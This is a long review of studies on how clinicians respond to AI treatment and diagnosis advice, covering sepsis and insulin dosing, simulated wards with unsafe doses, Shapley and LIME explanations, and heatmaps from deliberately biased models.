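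The variable chart could also mislead. One clinician rejected the advice after finding no good reason why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that kidneys clear, would favor starting fluid instead of a vasopressor. But like the list in the screen experiment, the chart described how the model had grouped the patient, not why it recommended fluid, so the clinician was judging the recommendation by reasons that weren't behind it. The researchers had also chosen their charting method partly because its output looked more clinically sensible than the alternatives, which doesn't ensure that the explanations reflect how the model works.

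Several clinicians said they would decide whether to trust the system from the published evidence, before using it, and some wanted a randomised trial. But doctors who don't trust the system won't follow it during a trial, so the trial may find no benefit even if the advice is good. One clinician's test was that the AI should agree with the clinician's own decisions 95% of the time, so that there would be no need to wake up at night. Such a system could save work, but it would have little room to improve treatment.

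### Does adjusting the advice help?

The study of 24 clinicians couldn't show whether negotiation leads to better treatment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 US critical care physicians and a newer model. The model uses data from similar past patients to estimate the risk of death for 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor.

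The model scored better than the doctors overall on records from 6,928 patients who were not in its training data. But its advantage disappeared, and may have reversed, in patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. A good average score on records, which is itself hard to estimate, can therefore hide poor advice for the patients doctors probably most want help with.

The experiment used six complex cases, and a panel of five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment in advance. Physicians saw one of three kinds of advice, and each physician also made one decision without advice.

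| Advice shown | Decisions the experts rated optimal | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone. They also did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid, even though the researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect against bad advice. But none of the three formats significantly improved on no advice (p = 0.077 for the single recommendation). The experiment is decent evidence that doctors can avoid being misled by a weak adviser, but only weak evidence that they can benefit from one.

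It is less clear how physicians withstood the poor advice. Physicians shown a single recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which looks like over-reliance. But when the advice was poor, physicians also tended to choose plans one step away from it, with slightly more or less of a drug, and these were often good plans. Sivaraman and colleagues think the advice made physicians reconsider the case and then adapt the recommendation. A simpler possibility is that some of the poor recommendations were close to the best treatment, so a small correction was enough. Seven of the 158 physicians who left comments wrote that the AI had made them think harder, which weakly supports the first explanation.

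### The simulated ward

These experiments all took place on a screen, but *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated ward. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each treated six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart, and a researcher playing the bedside nurse.

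The physician first assessed the patient, prescribed doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a vasopressor, for the next hour, and said whether they would like a senior colleague's opinion. A large screen then displayed the AI's recommended doses, and the physician prescribed again. The last question, and the most important for safety, was whether the physician would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's dose automatically. This separates a dose the physician merely disagrees with from one that seems dangerous. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* lists the same question among the planned measures for the bedside study.

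The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, without using a real AI. Each physician received six, two of which were unsafe because they proposed extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. Of the 228 trials, 76 had unsafe advice and 152 had safe advice.

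Physicians stopped the unsafe advice in 83% of trials and the safe advice in 29%, so they could clearly tell the two apart. The paper's abstract says 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this counts anyone who asked for a senior opinion as rejecting it, on the assumption that the senior doctor would have stopped it.

That assumption is reasonable for a well-staffed unit, but the 92% is generous. Physicians asked for a senior opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any advice, 36% after safe advice and 57% after unsafe advice. The unsafe advice therefore prompted some of the requests, but others would probably have come anyway, especially from junior physicians, who asked much more often than senior ones. At night, there may be nobody to ask. On the stricter count, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

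A physician could also stop an unsafe recommendation but still be influenced by it and prescribe a worse dose than before. Physicians changed at least one of their own doses in 46% of all trials. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were much further from normal practice, so giving them even a little weight could produce a large change. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations in weight of advice, which corrects for that distance. The physicians whom unsafe advice influenced most tended to ask for help, which is a safeguard if help comes.

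### What the physicians looked at

Around the recommendation, the screen displayed four explanations at once:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose's Q-value was than the alternatives'
- the predicted change in short-term mortality after a change of dose
- the five patient variables that had supposedly contributed most
- the three past patients who had supposedly influenced the model most

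These explanations are much richer than the single list in the screen experiment, and the first two concern the dose itself. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where physicians looked. The recordings worked for only 19 of the 38 physicians, and senior physicians were underrepresented among those 19.

Physicians' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times per scenario when the advice was unsafe, 37% more than the 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra looks went to the recommended dose. Looks at the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, which was not a significant difference. Physicians also did not go back to the chart or monitor more often to work out what was wrong.

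The higher figure, 94, is a quarter more than 75, and Nagendran and colleagues say they had too few participants to detect a difference, so these results do not establish that physicians ignore explanations when they need them most. The recordings suggest that physicians recognised a dangerous dose mostly from the dose itself. This is unsurprising, because a doctor who knows that a patient's blood pressure is already high can see that more vasopressor is a bad idea without a list of variables.

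To keep the experiment simple, the researchers used the same explanations for a given patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so the explanations couldn't have helped physicians much in telling the two apart. The simulated ward therefore cannot show whether faithful explanations would help physicians reject bad doses. It does show that most physicians could reject extreme doses without that help.

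Physicians nevertheless liked the explanations, rating them 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Only the explanation based on past patients was rated poorly, at 1.4. For each of the four explanations, a physician's rating was unrelated to how much they had looked at it. Looking is an imperfect measure of use, since a block of text takes longer to read than a chart, but a developer who relied on the ratings alone would have concluded that the explanations were a success. Clinicians also made little use of explanations in a later experiment on switching antibiotics.

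### The nurse's challenge

In practice, doctors prescribe among colleagues, who may press them to accept the AI's advice. In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the physician first said whether they would stop the dose, and the nurse then tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. The nurse followed a script that covered the technology's benefits and limitations and the legal position.

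In 36 of 38 cases the physician stuck to the original decision. In the other two, junior physicians had decided to stop an unsafe dose but then agreed to let it go ahead. With so few physicians, the true rate of such reversals could be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. The pressure was also mild compared with what physicians can face in a hospital. A junior doctor might find it much harder to refuse a consultant who favours the AI than a nurse reading from a script. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the same points could have prevented the two reversals, which is plausible but untested.

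### How much reassurance the ward gives

The 83% is good news for clinician oversight, and better than the antidepressant experiment suggested. But it probably overstates how often doctors would catch errors in practice, for several reasons.

The most important limitation is that the unsafe doses were extreme. The researchers chose doses that most specialists would find inappropriate, and doctors who piloted the scenarios agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. A real system may more often be moderately wrong, recommending a dose that looks defensible but is bad for the particular patient. Doctors seem to be good at catching extreme errors but much less good at catching moderate ones. In the 2026 experiment, where the poor advice came from a real model, physicians adopted the exact recommendation about as readily when it was poor as when it was good.

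The conditions were also favourable, because physicians had no time pressure and no other patients. They spent about five and a half minutes on each case. The researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively. A third of the advice was unsafe, and every scenario ended with a question about whether to stop it, so they had better reason to stay alert than a doctor who had seen months of sensible doses.

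Every physician had also prescribed a dose before seeing the AI's. This gives the doctor something to compare the advice with and makes a strange recommendation stand out. Hospitals could do the same by hiding the recommendation until the doctor has entered a dose, but this would take extra time, and Festor and colleagues did not test whether it helps. The task was also somewhat artificial. Intensive care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output and leave the nurse to adjust the dose, so in practice the nurse may be the one who has to notice an error.

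Physicians in the simulated ward also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Suppose a system gives 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are unsafe. At the ward's rates, doctors would stop 83 of the unsafe ones and 551 of the safe ones, so only about one stop in eight would prevent an unsafe dose. If the AI's doses were better than usual care, rejecting so many safe ones would lose much of the benefit.

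The harm from rejecting safe recommendations is hard to estimate. "Safe" in this experiment meant only that a dose was not extreme, and replacing one acceptable dose with another may make no difference to the patient. The physicians' own first doses for the same patient varied widely, so some disagreement with any single recommendation was inevitable. Rejecting safe advice seems harmless if usual care is as good as the AI's recommendations, but harmful if the AI's are better.

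## Insulin dosing and the limits of explanations computed afterwards

Researchers wrote the explanations used in the antidepressant experiment and the simulated ward, but a study of insulin dosing in Shanghai tested explanations that software had computed from a working model. Insulin dosing is convenient to study because doctors know whether most patient data should raise or lower the dose. For example, higher blood glucose usually calls for more insulin, and failing kidneys for less. Doctors can therefore spot an explanation that makes no medical sense, though it is much harder for them to spot one that makes sense but misdescribes the model.

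### How to split 7 units of insulin

Many computed explanations use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In medicine, the players are items of patient data, and the winnings are the difference those items make to the model's output.

Consider a toy model that recommends:

- 10 units of insulin with no data about the patient
- 14 units with only the glucose reading
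- 11 units with only the weight
- 17 units with both

The data add 7 units in total. Glucose's share depends on the order in which the model receives the data. If glucose comes first, it raises the dose from 10 to 14, which is 4 units. If it comes after weight, it raises the dose from 11 to 17, which is 6. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

glucose = [(14 − 10) + (17 − 11)] / 2 = 5

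weight = [(11 − 10) + (17 − 14)] / 2 = 2

These credits don't show the interaction between glucose and weight. Glucose alone adds 4 units and weight alone adds 1, but together they add 7. The extra 2 units arise because, in this model, high glucose raises the dose by more if the patient is heavy. Shapley values split those 2 units equally between glucose and weight. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) proposes a variant that lists interactions separately. For the toy model, the formula in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives 4 units for glucose, 1 for weight and 2 for the combination.

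The difference could matter on a ward if the laboratory withdraws the glucose reading because of an error. A doctor who subtracts glucose's 5 units from 17 would expect a dose of 12, but the model recommends 11 from weight alone. A different model might give 10, 15, 12 and 17 units in the same four situations, and the doctor's prediction would then be correct. Both models have the same Shapley values, so the doctor can't tell from the explanation which one the hospital is using.

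Someone also has to decide what "no data" means. Most models can't run with a blank, so the software fills each gap with a baseline value, often the average across patients. The 10 units are then the dose for a patient with average glucose and average weight. Comparing the patient with somebody else changes the credits:

| Comparison patient | Comparison patient's dose | Credit to glucose | Credit to weight |
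|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose, average weight | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Average glucose, same weight as this patient | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Same glucose as this patient, average weight | 14 | 0 | 3 |

Every row correctly describes the same model and the same 17-unit dose. If the comparison patient's glucose were even higher, this patient's glucose would normally get negative credit, although a doctor would still call it high.

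*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes choosing a suitable baseline as difficult. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper from outside medicine, recommends always reporting the baseline, because changing it changes the question being answered. A clinician who reads "weight: +2 units" without the baseline doesn't know whose weight the patient's is being compared with.

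Developers often justify Shapley values by citing a proof that no other method has the same set of desirable properties, such as credits that add up to the full difference in output. But Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that there are many ways to implement the idea. These give such different results that, in their view, the proof of uniqueness means little in practice.

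### Explanations that doctors helped to correct

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) set out to explain a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They used records from 1,275 patients at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai and 292 at two other hospitals. They chose the Shapley-Taylor variant so that the explanations would include interactions between inputs.

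An exact calculation would take far too long, because each extra input doubles the number of combinations to run, and 20 inputs make more than a million. The software instead runs the model on a sample of altered records, in which it has replaced some of the patient's data. It then fits a simple equation to the resulting doses and uses the equation's coefficients as the explanation.

Some of the first explanations looked medically wrong. Three experts and the engineers therefore turned medical knowledge into constraints, and the software began to search for coefficients that minimised a sum of two parts:

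mismatch with the model's doses + λ × violation of the medical constraints

The number λ sets how strictly a constraint applies. One constraint discouraged explanations in which a rise in glucose lowered the dose. Others covered changes in other diabetes drugs, the glucose readings most relevant to each injection, gaps in the record, and combinations of glucose and insulin. All of them applied only to the explanation, so the dosing model and the doses it recommended did not change.

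Three endocrinologists then picked the three most important influences on the dose in each of 40 cases. The software's top ten items included 58.6% of these picks with the original explanations and 80.6% with the constrained ones. The endocrinologists also judged individual items without knowing which version they came from. The share they judged sensible in both factor and direction rose from 63.3% with the original version to 79.8% with the constrained one.

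These are measures of plausibility. He and colleagues asked the endocrinologists what should influence a dose, not what had influenced the model, which a doctor cannot tell from a patient's chart. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) makes the general point that user studies can assess whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful to the model.

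### Did the corrections hide anything?

In the Shanghai records, doctors cut one patient's pre-lunch dose from 6 units to 3 the day before the prediction, and the patient's after-lunch glucose then rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. This combination is no medical reason to give less insulin, but the original explanation indicated that it had lowered the recommended dose, which He and colleagues call wrong. After they added a constraint, the explanation indicated that the combination had raised the dose.

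Since the dosing model had not changed, at most one of the two explanations can be faithful. If the original explanation was an estimation error, the constraint may have fixed it. But if the model did treat the combination as a reason for less insulin, the original explanation had revealed a fault in the model, and the constraint hid it. Medical knowledge can't settle which is true, because it concerns how a dose should respond to glucose, not how this model responds. The researchers could find out by changing the two entries separately and together, as in the toy example, and seeing which way the dose moves, but they report no such check.

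Without constraints, the software picks the formula's coefficients to reproduce the model's doses in the sample as closely as possible. Adding constraints can only leave that fit unchanged or make it worse. The final explanations aren't necessarily less faithful, because the sample is limited and a sensible medical rule can make a noisy estimate more stable. But the rule helps only if the model's doses follow it, and a clinician would want the explanation to show whether they do.

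The constraint on gaps in the record is particularly worrying because models can learn from missing data, for example when doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well. Users should know if the insulin model does this, but the constraint makes the explanation less likely to show it.

He and colleagues ran one check on the dosing model itself. They shuffled each input across patients, measured how much worse the predictions became, and found that earlier insulin doses were influential, broadly as their explanations suggested. This gives some reassurance about the average patient, but it can't confirm an explanation for one patient. They also criticised two standard methods because the results clashed with medical knowledge. One method showed no significant link between age and dose, which is a good reason to reject it only if the model uses age as a doctor would.

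Natural language processing researchers had warned about this kind of confusion years earlier. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that it is dangerous to treat plausibility and faithfulness as the same thing. Its example is a program that learns from human explanations to write reasons for another model's decisions. The same concern applies to the rationales that today's language models write. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because people ask for an explanation to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is right.

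I would not conclude that medical constraints are always a mistake.

If doctors are confident that higher glucose should never lower the dose, developers can build that rule into the dosing model itself. The explanation would then look sensible because the model follows the rule.

### Eight clinicians and 40 patients

He and colleagues also tested the explanations on eight clinicians, four with one to three years of experience and four with somewhat more. Each chose insulin doses for the same 40 cases three times: without AI, with the AI's dose, and with the AI's dose and its explanation. The error is the average absolute difference from the dose that three endocrinologists had agreed on for each case.

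| | No AI | AI dose alone | AI dose with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (out of 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The dose alone reduced the error by 0.13 units, and adding the explanation reduced it by another 0.12. The total reduction, from 1.14 to 0.89, was statistically significant, but neither step was significant by itself. These figures don't support the suggestion by He et al. that the dose alone contributed little and that explanations may therefore sometimes be indispensable.

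Even the 0.12 may not be due to the explanation. Every clinician went through the three conditions in the same order, at least a week apart, and saw the same patients each time without being told they were the same. By the last round they had already worked on each case twice and seen the AI's dose once. Some might have improved just as much if the last round had shown the dose alone again. A comparison group that saw only the dose in that round would have shown whether the explanation made a difference.

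Seeing the AI's dose alone made clinicians significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. Among the senior clinicians, adding the explanation raised confidence significantly but improved accuracy only modestly. Similarly, in the sepsis study, a chart improved clinicians' opinion of the AI but not their decisions.

The low error means only that the clinicians came closer to what specialists would prescribe, because the model learned from experts' doses, the constraints encoded experts' reasoning, and an expert panel set the reference answers. The experiment didn't measure any patient's glucose afterwards. It also included no deliberately wrong doses, so it can't show whether the explanations would help anyone reject one.

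The study included wrong explanations in 10 cases. The researchers shuffled the credits among the factors, and experts checked that none of the resulting explanations was plausible. Clinicians saw these explanations beside the AI's usual dose and did not know they were wrong. The benefit of the explanations, measured by a score that combined accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for junior clinicians.

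So the content of an explanation can matter, which the placebo comparison in the antidepressant experiment had not shown. But this test compared sensible reasons with nonsensical ones. Nonsensical reasons may discourage a clinician from using a good dose, and the lower score may partly reflect a loss of confidence, which is a fair reaction. A wrong dose with a sensible-looking explanation is more dangerous for patients, and the study did not deliberately show clinicians that combination.

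### Other ways computed explanations mislead

Patient data are often correlated, which makes it hard to assign credit to each input. Suppose an insulin model uses weight but not body mass index (BMI). Heavier patients tend to have a higher BMI, so the model's doses rise with both, and some versions of the Shapley value divide the credit between them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* gives an example in which an input the model doesn't use gets as much credit as one it does. Other versions avoid this by varying each input independently, but they may run the model on impossible patients, such as someone of average height who weighs 120 kg and has a BMI of 18.

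Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes how software that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record can appear to use race, because both correlate with race in the data. A separate model built to mimic its predictions might even use race and still predict well.

Different methods also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Apart from Shapley values, usually computed with software called SHAP, the most common method is LIME. It makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear equation to the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, 21 of whom had often encountered conflicting explanations. The researchers then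 showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Medical models have the same problem to varying degrees. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five factors, depending on the model and the stage of disease. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared three methods and found almost no agreement in how they ranked the data; the highest correlation was 0.11. But in *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME agreed completely on the top three factors.

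Two explanation methods can disagree without either being faulty, since they measure different things, and their agreement doesn't prove that both are faithful. A clinician who saw two different lists might reasonably trust neither. But a hospital normally shows clinicians the output of only one method, so they can't know whether another would have produced a different list.

Explanations can also change for reasons unrelated to the patient. LIME chooses its altered records at random, so it can rank the same patient's data differently each time it runs, according to *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a review. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, which used UK primary care records, compared LIME's explanations of two models' predictions for the same lung cancer patient. LIME gave age a weight of 0.15 for the model trained on equal numbers of patients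 with and without cancer, and 0.01 for the model trained on the unbalanced data. This is limited evidence against LIME, because it may have described both models correctly, but it shows how much an explanation can depend on a technical choice that clinicians never see.

Finally, even a perfectly faithful explanation can mislead a reader who takes it as a claim about the patient's body. A Shapley value describes how an input affected the model's output, which doesn't show that changing the input would change the patient's health. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may wrongly read such associations as causes. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) describes a well-known model that treated asthma as protective against severe pneumonia. Patients with asthma did better because doctors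 gave them intensive care early, so a doctor who concluded that they needed less care would have put them in danger.

### Can an explanation justify a dose?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that failures like these make current methods a poor basis for decisions about individual patients. A doctor about to prescribe needs to know whether an explanation is right for that patient, even if it is right for most patients.

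An explanation can be faithful to the model and still give no medical reason to accept the dose. Suppose a doctor learns, correctly, that high glucose added 5 units to the dose. The doctor still has to decide whether 5 units is the right amount, because the explanation would look the same whether the model had learned good practice or overtreatment. *Data over dialogue* (2025) likewise argues that the focus on explanation has led researchers to neglect justification.

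This argument is convincing about accepting a dose but less so about rejecting one. A doctor may know that a glucose reading came from a faulty meter, or that the patient had just drunk orange juice. An explanation that ranks this reading as the most important input gives the doctor a good reason to distrust the dose, but only if the explanation is faithful. A list of the data the model received might work nearly as well.

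Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing models rigorously rather than relying on explanations, using data from the hospital that developed them and from elsewhere. They caution against making explainability a condition of clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* also cautions against this on practical grounds, because for models too complex to read, such a requirement currently means using post-hoc explanations. But a good average test result can hide weak results in some patients, as it did with the newer sepsis model.

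European law gives patients some grounds to ask for an explanation. But neither the EU's AI Act nor its data protection regulation specifies what a meaningful explanation requires, according to *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026). A hospital might therefore try to satisfy the law with plausible explanations that don't reflect how the AI reached its recommendation.

### Rudin's alternative

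Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read. Her main argument is that explanations computed afterwards must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the user can't tell when.

"Must be wrong" is slightly too strong. The toy model's Shapley values of 5 and 2 are exact, but they measure only average effects, so two different models can have the same values. The argument applies more directly to explanations that approximate a model with a simpler equation, as LIME and the Shanghai software do.

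Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as laboratory results. In her best-known example, from criminal justice, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as commercial software with more than 130 inputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that developers who can read a model notice and fix faults in their data, which can make the final model more accurate.

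Insulin dosing looks like a good candidate for an interpretable model. In the Shanghai study, He and colleagues assume that simple models may do worse on complex problems, but they don't compare their neural network with a readable dosing model. Rudin has proposed that organisations introducing a black box be required to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Under a stricter version, they could not deploy the black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. Even the milder rule would have required the comparison missing from the Shanghai study.

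Blackman and Veerapen reply that limiting the choice to explainable models can never improve on the best model available without that limit. This is true but not very informative, because the limit may not reduce performance at all. Developers also have to choose among the models they can build from limited data, rather than all possible models, and a simple one may well perform better at another hospital.

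Another reply is that readable models also need computed explanations. *No silver bullet* argues that a person who follows a decision tree by eye may list many conditions that made no difference to the result, and that an algorithm is needed to find the smallest set that guarantees it. But the paper also notes that algorithms can do this rigorously and very efficiently for decision trees, which rather supports Rudin's preference for them. A more serious limit is that a readable model can still learn that asthma protects against pneumonia. Doctors would be more likely to notice the error, but they would have to correct it themselves.

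### London's case for tested accuracy

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable, and found no consensus and no trend over time. They identify the philosopher London as the leading opponent of such a requirement. London argues that medicine's knowledge of causes is often incomplete, so doctors already make many decisions they can't fully explain, such as prescribing some effective drugs without knowing how the drugs work. In London's view, careful testing justifies these prescriptions, and AI should be held to the same standard. Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it would then harm patients for little benefit.

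London argues that the model in the asthma example was correct, because patients with asthma really did have a lower risk of death given the care they usually received. The mistake would be to use this prediction to decide who needs intensive care, a task for which nobody had tested the model. This is a good answer, but it relies on hospitals knowing exactly what a model predicts and never using it for anything else. An explanation showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk would be a useful warning to a hospital about to make that mistake.

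Blackman and Veerapen collect several objections to comparing models with drugs. A model that works in one hospital may not work in the next, while a drug usually does. A model that had outperformed specialists during its development could not grade many eye images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. This is mainly a reason to test models locally, since an explanation would not have made the images gradable.

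A stronger objection to London is that accurate advice helps patients only if clinicians use it well. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them to more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice". The antidepressant experiment supports the objection, since clinicians did no better with advice that was mostly right. But explanations made no clear difference in that experiment, so it doesn't show that they solve the problem.

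London's standard of tested accuracy is also harder to meet for treatment than for diagnosis, because nobody can observe what another dose would have done for the same patient. Meeting it for prescribing would therefore require trials that measure patients' health, and these are still rare.

### In defence of post-hoc explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations don't reproduce a model's reasoning, but argue that they can still be useful. Human experts often can't report how they reached a judgement either, and doctors rely on their explanations anyway. Scientists also learn a good deal from simplified models that are literally false. In one diagnostic study the paper cites, explanations made experts more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

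The comparison with human experts is limited because a consultant who recommends more insulin usually gives medical reasons, which a colleague can check against the patient and question further, while a list of credits contains none. Hatherley and colleagues partly concede this, and propose combining post-hoc explanations with information about how developers built and tested the system and where it is known to fail. That would give a doctor better grounds for a decision, though most of the justification would come from the testing, as London and Ghassemi would prefer.

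They also suggest ways to reduce over-reliance, such as making clinicians decide first, as in the simulated ward, but hospitals could do this with or without an explanation.

Their most promising argument is that explanations can help people predict how a model will respond when its inputs change, as one experiment they cite found. A doctor who can do this knows something useful about the system without understanding its calculations. But the explanation must at least be right about the direction of each effect. A doctor who read the corrected explanation in Shanghai would expect the model to recommend more insulin when glucose rises after a dose cut. If the model recommends less, that doctor would be worse prepared for its mistake than a colleague who had seen no explanation.

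## Heatmaps and written explanations in diagnosis trials

Several of the larger trials of AI explanations concern diagnosis, not prescribing. They still matter for prescribing because they tested hundreds of people, included wrong AI advice, and compared explanation formats now entering prescribing tools, particularly reasons written by a language model.

### Heatmaps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for hospital patients in 13 US states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous loss of lung function. For each patient, they judged the likelihood of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have more than one.

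In a trial the University of Michigan registered as *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI. For six more, they also saw an AI model's score from 0 to 100 for each possible cause. The scores came from an ordinary model in three of these cases and from a deliberately biased one in the other three. Each clinician saw scores from only one of three biased models. One predicted pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over, another predicted heart failure in everyone with a body mass index of at least 30, and the third predicted COPD whenever the X-ray had gone through a certain image filter.

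About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one from the biased pneumonia model. The overlay marks the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae instead of the lungs, because the model was estimating age from features such as bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected clinicians to notice such an obvious fault and disregard the prediction.

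Clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time without AI. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the figures with it:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have done nothing or may have recovered more than half of the loss. The trial is good evidence that heatmaps did not solve the problem, but it does not show that they had no benefit.

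One reason may be that a heatmap shows which pixels influenced the model but not how it used them. A clinician has to infer from highlighted vertebrae that the model is using age, and two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients. Heatmaps also appeared only for scores of 50 or more, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, so they could not help anyone spot a disease the model had missed.

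*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, in which heatmaps also added little. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, then to 88.5% with heatmaps.

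### From a wrong diagnosis to a wrong treatment

Clinicians in the 2023 trial also recommended treatments, according to the University of Michigan, but the trial's main results concern diagnosis. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 259 clinicians, shows the effect on treatment more clearly. It covered the same illness, and each cause had one standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

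The follow-up tested whether hiding doubtful predictions would protect clinicians, and did not test heatmaps. Some participants saw every prediction. Others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction and a few right ones. The results below cover only the conditions where the researchers had marked the prediction as potentially harmful.

| | Treatment decisions that were right | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments not given |
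|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions made clinicians both overtreat and undertreat. Withholding them fixed the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Clinicians had to confirm before continuing that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was free of the disease, but some may still have taken it that way. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention away from the missing one. An empty recommendation box in a prescribing tool might similarly look like advice to prescribe nothing.

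Undertreatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age and profession. The method was also tested under more favourable conditions than a hospital could reproduce, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, while a system in clinical use would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

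### Written reasons for a skin diagnosis

Heatmaps take some interpretation, but a language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared these two formats and two others in 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

Lay participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of them. Each participant saw its predictions in one of four formats: with a confidence level only, with a heatmap, with similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

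| Format | Change in lay accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Across both columns, the formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. We would expect this pattern if the explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's advice but no better at judging whether it was right.

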